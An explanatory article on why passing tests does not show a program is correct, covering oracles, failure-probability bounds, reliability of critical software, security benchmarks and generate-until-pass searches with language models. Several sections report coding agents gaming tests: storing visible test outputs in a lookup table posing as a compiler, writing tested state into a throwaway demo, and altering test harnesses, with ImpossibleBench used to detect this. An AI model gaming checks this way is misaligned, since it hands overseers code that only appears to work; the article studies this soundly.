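# Code that passes its tests and fails on inputs nobody tried

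## How a wrong program passes its tests

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. Testers can try only some of the inputs it will receive in use, so a program may pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. This has always been true of testing, but it matters more when passing the tests becomes the goal, as it does for automatic procedures that search for a program and for language models that write code, run the tests and revise until they pass. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecBench* that coding agents, models that do this with little human help, now produce more code than developers can meaningfully review, which leaves the tests as the main check on the result.

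### Specifications, test cases and oracles

A specification states what a program should do for every input it has to handle. It may be a formal document, a sentence from a colleague or a bug report. A test case is one input and a check on what the program does with it. A test suite is the finite set of test cases that a program must pass before its users accept it. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a reference guide to software engineering, gives the standard definition of testing, in which testers select a finite set of cases from a domain that is usually infinite. The guide calls a defect in the code a fault and the observable wrong behaviour a failure. A fault causes failures only on certain inputs, and some faults never cause any.

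A test case needs a source for the right answer. Testers call this source an oracle, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues trace to William Howden's work of 1978 in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. An oracle can be a written specification, an earlier version of the program, an obvious sign of failure such as a crash or, where nothing automatic will do, a person. Many test suites store the expected answer beside the input. Others compare the program's output with that of a reference solution, a program the testers assume is correct.

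A test suite can err by accepting a wrong program (a false pass) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team at Alibaba, 2026) uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative" for these errors, and *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses "miss" and "false alarm" for the same errors in a single verdict.

Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness by comparing an oracle with an imagined judge that is always right. An oracle is sound if the judge would accept everything it accepts, and complete if it accepts everything the judge would accept. In general, an oracle cannot be both. These definitions apply to the verdict on a single run, but a test suite is used to judge the whole program. A suite can therefore pass a wrong program even when each of its checks is right, because none of them covers the inputs on which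 the program fails. Oracles can also be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports errors in the reference solutions of HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python problems.

### The largest product of two numbers

Take a small task. Given a list of two or more whole numbers, return the largest product of any two of them. The suite has four test cases:

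- [3, 5, 2] gives 15
- [1, 1] gives 1
- [0, 7, 4] gives 28
- [-2, 3, 4] gives 12

The second case also shows that two equal numbers in different positions count as two numbers, which the wording leaves unclear. Here are three programs that pass all four cases.

```python
def two_largest(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[-1] * s[-2]

def right(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return max(s[-1] * s[-2], s[0] * s[1])

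def table(xs):
    answers = {(3,5,2): 15, (1,1): 1, (0,7,4): 28, (-2,3,4): 12}
    return answers.get(tuple(xs), 0)
```

The program `two_largest` multiplies the two largest numbers. On [-10, -9, 1] it multiplies 1 by -9 and returns -9, but the largest product is -10 times -9, which is 90. Its author forgot that two negative numbers have a positive product. The program `right` also multiplies the two smallest numbers and returns the larger product.

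A short argument shows that this is enough. No two non-negative numbers have a larger product than the two largest numbers, and no two negative numbers have a larger product than the two smallest. A pair with one of each has a product of zero or less, and in any list of three or more numbers some other pair does at least as well. A list of two has only one pair. The argument covers every list, which no number of test runs could do. A quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM had the same asymmetry. Readers needed only one bad case to reject each faulty version, but they had to look for an argument to support the version that seemed sound.

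For three numbers, `two_largest` returns a wrong answer whenever the median is negative, unless all three are equal. That happens in 4,290 of the 9,261 possible lists of three whole numbers from -10 to 10, or 46%. The suite misses the fault because none of its four lists contains two negative numbers. A much larger suite could miss a fault that affects fewer inputs.

The third program, `table`, contains no multiplication. It stores the four expected answers and returns 0 for any other list. Replacing that 0 with any other number gives another wrong program that passes all four tests. A wrong program can also be nearly correct. If we add a line to `right` that returns 7 for the list [100, 200], the new program is wrong on that list only and still passes every test. A similar change would work for any other untested list, and there are infinitely many of those, so infinitely many wrong programs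 pass the tests. A fifth test case would eliminate some of them and still leave infinitely many.

Passing the suite is not enough to identify the right program. Whether a passing program is right depends a lot on how it was produced. A person trying to solve the task is unlikely to write `table`, but a search that keeps any program that passes could well return it.

### Dijkstra's remark

"Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." wrote the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). He reached this conclusion by considering a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform hardly any of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be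 right because nobody could know in advance which ones they would use.

Dijkstra concluded that a tester who sees only a mechanism's inputs and outputs can check only a sample of its behavior. A convincing case for correctness has to use the mechanism's internal structure. The argument above about pairs of numbers does this on a small scale, since it relies on what `right` computes rather than on its test results.

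Testing can prove a program correct when the inputs are finite and few enough to try them all. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains this limit to the remark and points out that it appears in Dijkstra's own essay. A computer can run through all 9,261 lists in a moment. A program that gets every one right has no bugs on those lists, though it might still fail on a list of four numbers.

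### Right programs that fail

False rejections usually come from tests that require more than the specification does. Suppose somebody adds a fifth test case to the suite above that requires the program to return 0 for the one-number list [4]. The task doesn't specify what to do with one-number lists, so a program that stops with an error is as reasonable as one that returns 0, but it fails the test.

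*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A bug report said that a date-entry component crashed when a request contained a very large year, month or day. The test that came with the developers' fix requires the component to return exactly "0-0-0" for such input, a string that does not appear in the report. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the component already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

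Two language models looked for such tests in two benchmarks that grade coding agents on real repositories, by comparing each task's description with its tests. Both models flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. These figures are estimates, since the models make mistakes. On tasks that earlier evidence had already shown to be good or bad, the pair caught 89% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones, though the 4% figure comes from Verified alone.

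False rejections are harder to prove than false passes. One wrong program that passes is enough to show that a test suite is weak, but when a program fails, somebody has to read the specification to decide whether it is actually wrong. Aggarwal and Hu note that loosening a strict test can also let wrong programs through.

### Three kinds of false pass

Some false passes are honest mistakes. The author tries to solve the whole task but makes an error that no test case covers, as with `two_largest`. Liu and colleagues show an example from ChatGPT on HumanEval's problem 58, which asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. The code built the correct sorted list, but its last line converted the list to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. For the original test inputs, the sets held a few small numbers, such as 2 and 3, which Python returned in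 ascending order, so all the tests passed. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the usual version of Python returns 8, 1, 6. HumanEval has 9.6 tests per problem on average, and half of its problems have seven or fewer.

A narrow fix handles the cases its author considered but not everything the specification covers. Suppose a user reports that `two_largest` returns -9 on [-10, -9, 1], and the programmer adds a rule: if the first two numbers are negative, return their product. The program now passes the four tests and handles the reported case, but it still returns -9 on [1, -10, -9]. Bug reports tend to lead to this kind of repair because a report typically shows one instance of a fault, and the programmer has to work out how far it extends.

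Programs written from scratch can be narrow too. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to build a SQL database, a system that answers queries about tables of data. The agents could run a set of visible tests as they worked, and the researchers used held-out tests for the final score. Agents often wrote separate handlers for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and each handler passed its own visible tests. But the handlers shared no record of which columns existed, so a query that joined two tables and then grouped by a joined column failed, even though the specification called for such combinations. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. *Building to the Test (2026)* describes a more extreme case, in which agents were asked for a software library and could check their work against the tests. They wrote the tested state directly into a throwaway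 demo and left the library unused or missing.

Special-casing goes further by recognising the tested inputs and returning their expected answers, as `table` does. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, an agent that had to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input and returned the stored output, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. When the researchers inspected programs by hand, they found that such deliberate exploits were rare and incomplete features were much more common. They use "reward hacking" for the whole gap between visible and held-out scores, so a large gap does not necessarily mean that an agent set out to cheat.

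It is hard to infer intent from finished code, but *ImpossibleBench (2025)* helps by altering a test so that it contradicts the specification. For instance, a check that f(2) equals 4 is changed to require 5. No program that follows the specification can then pass. In the running example, if the stored answer for [3, 5, 2] became 16, both `two_largest` and `right` would fail, but a `table` copied from the altered suite would pass.

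All three wrong programs below pass the original four tests, and they differ on other lists.

| Input | Right answer | `two_largest` (honest mistake) | With the added rule (narrow fix) | `table` (special-casing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 6, 5] | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| [-10, -9, 1] | 90 | -9 | 90 | 0 |
| [1, -10, -9] | 90 | -9 | -9 | 0 |

Altering the test harness, the code that runs the tests and records the results, is a different failure from overfitting to visible tests because it corrupts the check itself. The Qwen Team counts the two separately.

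### A fault that waited for larger arrays

Honest mistakes can last for years in code that able programmers have read and tested. Binary search finds an item in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the version he had written for Java's standard library contained a fault, and that it had gone unnoticed for "nine years or so" until it broke somebody's program. The fault sits in the line that finds the middle:

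`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

A Java `int` can be at most 2^31 - 1, or 2,147,483,647. If `low` and `high` add up to more than that, the sum wraps round to a negative number, and the program looks for an element at a negative position. This can happen only when the array has more than 2^30 elements, a little over a billion.

The bug record at OpenJDK (2004), the project that maintains Java's source code, includes a program that triggers the fault by searching an array of 1.1 billion bytes for a value stored in the last position. The first five steps work correctly. On the sixth, `low` is 1,065,625,000 and `high` is 1,099,999,999, so their sum is about 18 million over the limit and wraps round to -2,129,342,297. Half of that, rounded down, is -1,064,671,149, the position shown in the reporter's error message. The record dates from May 2004, two years before Bloch's post, and lists similar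 faults in other parts of the library.

The binary search in Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* had the same fault as Bloch's version. Bentley proved the program correct and tested it, yet the fault remained for two decades. He described the faulty line as taking the average of two numbers, rounded down. That description is mathematically correct, but the line fails on a computer when the numbers are large. The tests were not careless for their time. Bloch writes that arrays of a billion elements were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

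The repair is to compute `low + ((high - low) / 2)`, which never exceeds `high`. Java's tests now cover the case. The header of Debian's copy of *BigBinarySearch.java*, an OpenJDK test file, gives the number of the 2004 bug and describes a search of collections larger than 2^30. Even after the repair, Bloch said only that he strongly suspected the code was free of bugs. He corrected the post in February 2008 after Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed out that its fix for C and C++ still added the two numbers in a way that could overflow. The C standard does not define what happens then.

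## What a clean test run says about inputs never tried

Java's binary search went years without a reported failure. Such a record is some evidence that a program works, and basic probability theory is enough to calculate how strong that evidence is.

### The chance that every test misses

A program's failure probability, p, is the chance that it errs on one input drawn at random from the inputs it receives in use. It handles that input correctly with probability 1 - p. If the program doesn't change during testing and the tester draws n such inputs independently, a faulty program passes all n tests with probability (1 - p)^n.

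Suppose a program fails on one input in a thousand. The chance that 100 random tests all miss the fault is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 tests.

Large faults show up much sooner. The program `two_largest` fails on 46% of lists of three whole numbers from -10 to 10. The four handwritten cases all missed this fault, but four lists drawn at random from that range would all miss it only 8% of the time, and ten would all miss it 0.2% of the time.

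p depends on both the program and how it is used. A shop that runs `two_largest` only on prices will never see it fail, so for that shop p is zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to use test results from one setting to predict reliability in another.

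### Three divided by n

A tester usually doesn't know p, but can work out how large it could be before a clean run of n tests would be surprising. If "surprising" means having less than a 5% chance, the limit is the p that solves (1 - p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly -3. For small p, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so the limit is about 3/n.

After 100 clean tests, the limit is therefore about 3%. Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have seen no case of a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. The exact limits, next to the chance of missing a fault with p = 0.001, are as follows:

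| Clean random tests | Chance of missing a fault with p = 0.001 | 95% upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.6% | 53% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 26% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.03% |

If HumanEval's ten or so tests per problem were random draws, a program could pass all of them and still plausibly fail on a quarter of its inputs.

The 95% means that a program whose failure probability p is above the limit would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this program's p is below the limit. Calculating that chance requires a prior belief about p from before the tests, and people with different priors will reach different answers.

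The rule also needs the tests to be independent draws from real use. A hundred near-identical tests provide little more information than one. The oracle has to be right every time, since a failure that it accepts counts as a success. The bound weakens if somebody picked the program because it passed these tests. The program also has to stay the same, so any repair restarts the count. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most models of software reliability assume that every repair works, although a bad one can make a program much less reliable than it was.

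### Chosen tests and random tests

Programmers rarely choose test inputs at random. They pick an ordinary case, an empty list, a negative number and whatever else worries them. This is an informal version of partition testing, in which the tester divides the inputs into classes and tries one or more from each.

Dividing inputs into classes and choosing how many tests each class gets can work better or worse than random testing. Suppose half of a program's use falls in class A, where it never fails, and half in class B, where it fails on 20% of inputs. The overall failure rate is 10%, so ten random tests all miss the fault with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. Five tests from each class miss it 33% of the time. Ten tests from class B miss it 11% of the time, but nine from A and one from B miss it 80% of the time. Giving each class exactly its share of real use is never worse than random testing,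 because the weighted geometric mean of the classes' success rates is never larger than their weighted arithmetic mean, but the gain can be very small.

In the 1980s Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with partition testing by simulation and found little difference between them. In one of their cases, 32 random tests were as good at exposing a failure as one test from each of 25 classes of inputs. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, suspected that the simulation was unfair to partition testing, so they varied the number of classes, the number of tests in each and how uniformly the inputs within a class passed or failed. Under the same basic model, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

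Partition testing did clearly better than random testing only when it put extra tests where failures were likely. In another simulation, random testing rarely drew inputs from many of the classes. Partition testing did much better if the program failed on every input in some of those classes, but if hardly any of them failed that way, the tests run on them were wasted and random testing did better.

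The largest-product task shows why. If a tester groups the lists of three numbers by how many negatives they contain, `two_largest` fails on all but ten of the 4,300 lists with two or more negatives, so a single test from that group almost certainly exposes the fault. If the tester groups the same lists into sorted and unsorted, the program fails on 46% of each group, so the division doesn't help. To choose the useful division, someone has to suspect that negative numbers cause failures, and the programmer who wrote `two_largest` did not.

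Hamlet and Taylor therefore proposed what they called suspicion testing, in which testers put extra effort into code by the least experienced programmer on a project, code with a history of failures, late design changes, and any routine that makes its author uneasy.

After fixing the failures they found, testers still have to decide whether the program is good enough to release, and deliberately chosen tests are poor evidence for that. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, so showing that a program fails less than once in a million uses takes about 4.6 million clean random tests. Hamlet and Taylor estimate that 100 clean partition tests, one from each class, show only that the failure probability is below about 1 in 25. A release test made up of cases that exposed earlier bugs is even weaker evidence, since passing it mostly shows that those bugs are gone.

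These results come from simulations and assumptions about where failures lie, and Hamlet and Taylor say empirical studies are needed to validate them. Random testing on this scale also needs an oracle that can judge millions of outputs automatically, which most programs don't have. Still, it seems right to me, as a matter of probability, that choosing tests deliberately is a good way to find faults but only tests that resemble real use can measure how often a program fails.

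### Failure rates too small to test

Some software has to fail at a far lower rate than any of these. Littlewood and Strigini report that civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. That requirement is reasonable, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

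Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail with probability 10^-9 on a ten-hour mission, or about once in 10 billion hours on average. Seeing a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

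Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a program run for t0 hours without failing, the chance that it runs another t hours without failing is t0 / (t0 + t). For that observer, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. An observer can reach the same confidence with less testing only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, and that belief needs its own evidence.

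Engineers have tried several ways round this:

- **Extrapolating from repairs.** A reliability growth model records how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extends the trend. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. On the fitted trend it would reach the airliner level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.
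- **Running several versions and taking a vote.** If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than it allows. Some inputs are simply harder than others, and they catch out several programmers at once.
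- **Relying on a good record.** If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12. That is far too low for a claim about one failure in a billion hours.

Longer testing also brings diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures grew 3.7-fold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testing finds the easily triggered bugs early, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

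The one exception is a system that acts rarely and can be tested quickly, which needs much less testing time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second per test, could meet the same target after 16 days of testing. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testing time can't be shortened this way.

Software can still be highly reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year before a large outage in 1990, but people knew that from years of service on many copies. Before a system enters service, engineers can avoid depending on a reliability figure that nobody can check. British guidelines for nuclear power barred engineers from assuming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. That figure is low enough to be useful, and about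 30,000 clean random tests are enough to support it at the 95% level. Separate protective systems have to provide the rest of the safety.

### Rare failures that cost a great deal

So far every failure has counted the same, but failures differ enormously in cost. Suppose two programs process invoices. Program A prints the wrong date on one invoice in 100, and each mistake costs $5 to fix. Program B's only fault is that it deletes the customer's records when an invoice total is exactly zero, which happens once in 100,000 invoices and costs $100,000. The expected loss per invoice is the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost, which is $0.05 for Program A and $1 for Program B.

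| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in use | 99% | 99.999% |
| Cost of one failure | $5 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss per invoice | $0.05 | $1.00 |
| Chance of passing 1,000 random tests | 0.004% | 99% |

Program B has the better pass rate but loses twenty times as much money. After a thousand random tests, a tester would almost certainly reject A and accept B. Running more random tests is inefficient, since 100,000 of them would still miss B's fault more than a third of the time, while a single handwritten test with a total of zero would find it. Hamlet and Taylor have doubts about partition testing, but they call it the only way to attack catastrophic failures. The tester starts from the failure, works back to the conditions that could cause it, and tests those.

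Using the 3/n limit to calculate expected loss can mislead in the other direction, by overstating the loss. After 1,000 clean tests the limit on B's failure probability is 0.3%, which at $100,000 a failure comes to $300 an invoice, 300 times the true figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against this use of 95% limits and recommends a full probability distribution for p that draws on everything known about the case. That method is better, but with an event this rare the answer will depend heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand.

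### When an attacker picks the input

Multiplying by frequency assumes that inputs arrive without regard to the fault, but an attacker looks for inputs that trigger it. The version of `right` from the previous section returns 7 for the list [100, 200] and is correct everywhere else. If its users send random pairs of numbers between 0 and 999, it fails on average once in a million uses, and a million random tests would miss the fault 37% of the time. Anyone who reads the code can trigger the fault on the first attempt. Its rarity makes it harder to find, but an attacker who finds it once can trigger it as often as they like.

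Ordinary tests are also a poor guide here because they check that a program does what its users want, and a vulnerable program usually does that. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which a coding agent running the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild part of a Java application that imports archives of YAML files, a text format for structured data. The agent wrote 207 lines, compiled the project, wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. The agent had used the YAML library's default loader, which lets a file specify which Java classes the program creates objects from, so anyone who uploads an archive can choose them. Two other models used the library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

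Benchmarks that score the same program for both function and security are fairly recent. *BaxBench* (2025) tested 11 models on 392 tasks that involved writing the server side of web applications, covering 28 scenarios in each of 14 programming frameworks. Even the leading models rarely produced code that was both correct and secure. *DualGauge* (2025) argues that earlier benchmarks did not judge both qualities on the same program, and it uses a language model to decide whether a program defended against a hostile input.

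The benchmark by Wu and colleagues, published in October 2026, is larger in scope. They started from 150 known vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 written up by security experts. For each one, they removed code from the vulnerable project and asked an agent to fill in a function, rewrite whole files or rebuild a larger part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks in seven languages. The instructions describe what the code should do without mentioning security. The hidden functional tests pass on both the vulnerable and the repaired version of the original, while the security tests attack the running program and pass only on the repaired one.

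Six frontier models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. On 252 of the 450 tasks, no model produced code that passed both. Success varied a lot by type of weakness. Across the six models, 34% of attempts succeeded on memory safety, where the defence is often a bounds check that careful programmers include anyway. Only 0.7% succeeded where the program had to withhold sensitive information, which depends on a policy that the instructions never stated.

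These figures do not estimate how much everyday generated code is vulnerable, because Wu and colleagues chose places where real programmers had already made a mistake and favoured the harder cases. Their experts reviewed 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's vulnerable code from memory, so part of the gap comes from what the models had seen in training. Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen team, and a Qwen model helped write the tests and was also evaluated on them, though it ranked in the middle.

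One could also object that a program is not wrong if it does everything the instructions ask. Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with one added sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks that passed both sets of tests changed as follows.

| Model | Security not mentioned | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
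| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The objection explains a good part of the gap for three of the models, since a plain request raised their scores by 15 to 22 points and barely changed how often the code worked. Most tasks still failed even when the requirement was explicit. The request helped least with code that has to keep data private or refuse to contact certain addresses, where the agent must first work out what an attacker would want.

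## Searching for code until the tests pass

The 3/n rule assumes that somebody wrote the program before testing it. A search produces many programs, runs the same test suite on each and keeps one that passes. Passing is weaker evidence here, because the search would have rejected any program that failed.

### Accuracy among accepted programs

Suppose a procedure writes programs for some task, and each program is right with chance c. A right program always passes the suite, and a wrong one passes with chance f. On any one try, the procedure writes a right program that passes with chance c, and a wrong program that passes with chance (1 - c)f. The share of right programs among those that pass is therefore

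c / (c + (1 - c)f)

If c = 0.2 and f = 0.1, then out of 1,000 programs, 200 are right and pass, and 80 of the 800 wrong ones pass too. So 200 of the 280 accepted programs are right, or 71%. On a harder task, with c = 0.02 and f still at 0.1, only 20 programs are right and 98 of the 980 wrong ones pass. The share of accepted programs that are right falls to 17%, even though the tests still catch 90% of the wrong ones.

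The number of tries does not appear in the formula. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact result for a procedure that makes N tries and submits one of the accepted programs at random. The chance of success is the accuracy above multiplied by the chance that at least one program passes. More tries raise the second factor towards 1 and leave the first alone. For c = 0.02 and f = 0.1, the results are as follows:

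| Programs tried | Submits a right program | Submits a wrong program | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.8% | 88.2% |
| 10 | 12.1% | 59.4% | 28.5% |
| 100 | 16.9% | 83.1% | under 0.001% |

After 100 tries, the procedure almost always finds code that passes the tests, but that code is wrong five times in six. Someone who checks only whether the tests pass would see the success rate rise from 12% to nearly 100%.

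Better tests help. If a fraction c of generated programs are right and a fraction f of wrong ones pass the tests, passing multiplies the odds that a program is right by 1/f. Reaching 99% accuracy among the programs that pass then requires an f of about 1 in 400 when c is 0.2, and about 1 in 4,850 when c is 0.02, so harder tasks need stricter tests. If f is zero, as with a sound proof checker, every accepted program is right and extra tries only take more time.

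The value of f depends on the procedure as well as the tests. A procedure that can read the expected answers and copies them into a table has an f of 1, so passing the tests is no evidence that its programs are right.

False rejections do less harm when the procedure has many attempts, because it can write another correct program. With few attempts, they can do a lot of harm. Iyengar studied an agent's patches for the issues in SWE-bench Verified, using a language model to judge each patch. When the agent wrote one patch per issue, it solved 32.5% of the issues without the judge and 25.1% with it, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

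### How many tests a thousand candidates need

The formula needs a value for f, which a tester rarely knows. A different calculation, which doesn't need f, gives the number of random tests that would make it unlikely for any bad program to pass them all.

A program is bad, for this calculation, if it fails on at least 1% of the inputs it will receive. One bad program passes n random tests with probability at most 0.99^n. If a search tries 1,000 programs, the chance that at least one bad program passes is at most 1,000 × 0.99^n, because it can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. This limit, called the union bound, holds even if the programs resemble one another and all face the same tests.

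To bring the sum down to 5%, n has to be about 990. For a single program, about 300 tests are enough. In general, the number of tests is

(ln m + ln 20) / p

where m is the number of programs, p is the failure probability to rule out, and the 20 comes from the 5%. The logarithm makes this cheaper than it might look. A million candidates need about 1,700 tests.

Three hundred random tests are too few for a search over 1,000 programs. If every program fails on exactly 1% of inputs, about 49 of them will pass all 300 tests, and only one has to pass for the search to succeed. The problem is much worse with small test suites. After ten random tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on a single program's failure probability is 26%. If a search picked the program from 1,000 candidates, the limit is 63%.

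### When the search can see the results

The union bound adds up the chances for programs that do not depend on the tests. A search that draws programs blindly meets this condition, and so does one that receives only "failed" after each failure and stops at the first pass. Its second program is whatever it writes after one failure and its third is whatever it writes after two, so no other information about the tests can affect the code.

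The condition no longer holds once the search uses information about which tests failed. With 1,000 tests there are 2^1000 possible patterns of passes and failures, and the search could produce a different program for each. The bound has to cover all of those programs, so after a single round of such feedback, its limit on the failure probability stays above 50% however many tests the suite contains.

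The program may still be correct without that guarantee. A programmer who learns that a test with negative numbers failed may understand the mistake and fix it for every list, but could also use that information to write a fix that covers only the failing list. A search that repeats such narrow fixes will pass a suite of any size, because each round removes one failure and the tests never change. The 3/n rule would apply again if the final program were tested on new random inputs drawn after the search finished.

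### Drawing programs from a language model

Blind search means drawing programs from a language model until one passes the tests. It became popular in the early 2020s, partly because people hoped that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by making more attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this idea on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems.

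They kept the programs that passed each benchmark's original tests, then checked them with the much larger test suites that Liu and colleagues had built for the same problems. Most models wrote 200 programs per problem for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and the relationship was close to linear across several families of models. If a weak model's accepted programs are right less often than a strong model's first attempts, more tries won't let it catch up. This was true of several models when compared with GPT-4o, the strongest in the study.

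The wrong programs were mostly ordinary mistakes. One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a model called CodeGen answered:

```python
def get_positive(l):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The call to `int` turns 2.5 into 2, but the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program, which had to sort number words such as "three" and "one", returned a repeated word only once. A few cases are debatable, such as a program that stopped with an error on an empty list where the larger suite expected an empty list back. Stroebl and colleagues say the problems are often unclear about such inputs.

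The share of wrong programs also rose with the number of attempts, even though each draw is independent of the last. This happens because most problems are either easy or hard for a given model. The easy ones drop out after a try or two, so later attempts go to problems where wrong programs are common.

Stroebl and colleagues turn this into a simple model, using rates they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model treats 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% chance that a program is right, and the other 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. A wrong program passes the tests 25% of the time. The figures below follow from those rates. The last column gives the most harm a wrong program can do, as a multiple of the benefit of a right one, for the attempt to still be worthwhile.

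| Attempt | Chance that the problem is hard | Share wrong among programs accepted on this attempt | Worth making if a wrong program costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 16% | 5.1 |
| Second, after one rejection | 83% | 42% | 1.4 |
| Third, after two rejections | 97% | 58% | 0.7 |

At these rates, a single try is right 56% of the time, and unlimited tries raise that to 72%. A model that is right more than 72% of the time on its first try stays ahead no matter how many tries the other gets.

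The last column matters because a wrong program that somebody accepts and uses can do harm, unlike one that fails its tests. Stroebl and colleagues scored a right program as +1, no program as 0, and a wrong accepted program as a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They shuffled the same 200 programs per problem 1,000 times to see how the score changed with the number of tries. With a loss of 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though the calculation treated computing as free. With a high enough loss, the best choice was not to try at all. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly, so more tries improved the score when the loss was small. The researchers found no explanation for the difference.

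These models are old now, and HumanEval's original tests are unusually thin. Both facts affect the height of the ceiling, but a ceiling exists for any f above zero. Stroebl and colleagues also had tests that people wrote. In practice there are often no such tests, and a model has to write the tests as well as the code.

Iyengar revisited these questions in October 2026 and found what looks like the opposite pattern. Across 17 models on HumanEval, wrong programs from stronger models passed the original tests far more often. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar measured f, the chance that a wrong program passes, while the main result of Stroebl and colleagues is the chance that a passing program is right, which also depends on c. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make are subtler and harder to catch.

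Two invented models show how both can be true. If a weak model has c = 0.05 and f = 0.015, 78% of its accepted programs are right. If a strong model has c = 0.88 and f = 0.31, 96% are right. The strong model's wrong programs pass the tests about twenty times as often, yet a larger share of its accepted programs is right. An estimate of f therefore goes out of date when the model changes, and a suite that caught nearly all of one model's mistakes may miss a third of another's.

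For HumanEval and MBPP, Iyengar's self-described replication reanalyses the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so it adds no independent data on those benchmarks. The new evidence comes from CodeContests, a set of competition problems, where Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against both the public tests and the full test set. Wrong programs from stronger models again passed the public tests more often than those from weaker models. But wrong programs rarely passed overall, and no model solved most of the problems, so on CodeContests the shortage of right programs mattered more than the weakness of the tests.

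This fits another of Iyengar's results, that a search of N tries loses at most N times the average f compared with using a suite that never accepts a wrong program. If the average is 0.1%, ten tries lose at most one percentage point. This maximum loss becomes a problem when f is large or the search is long.

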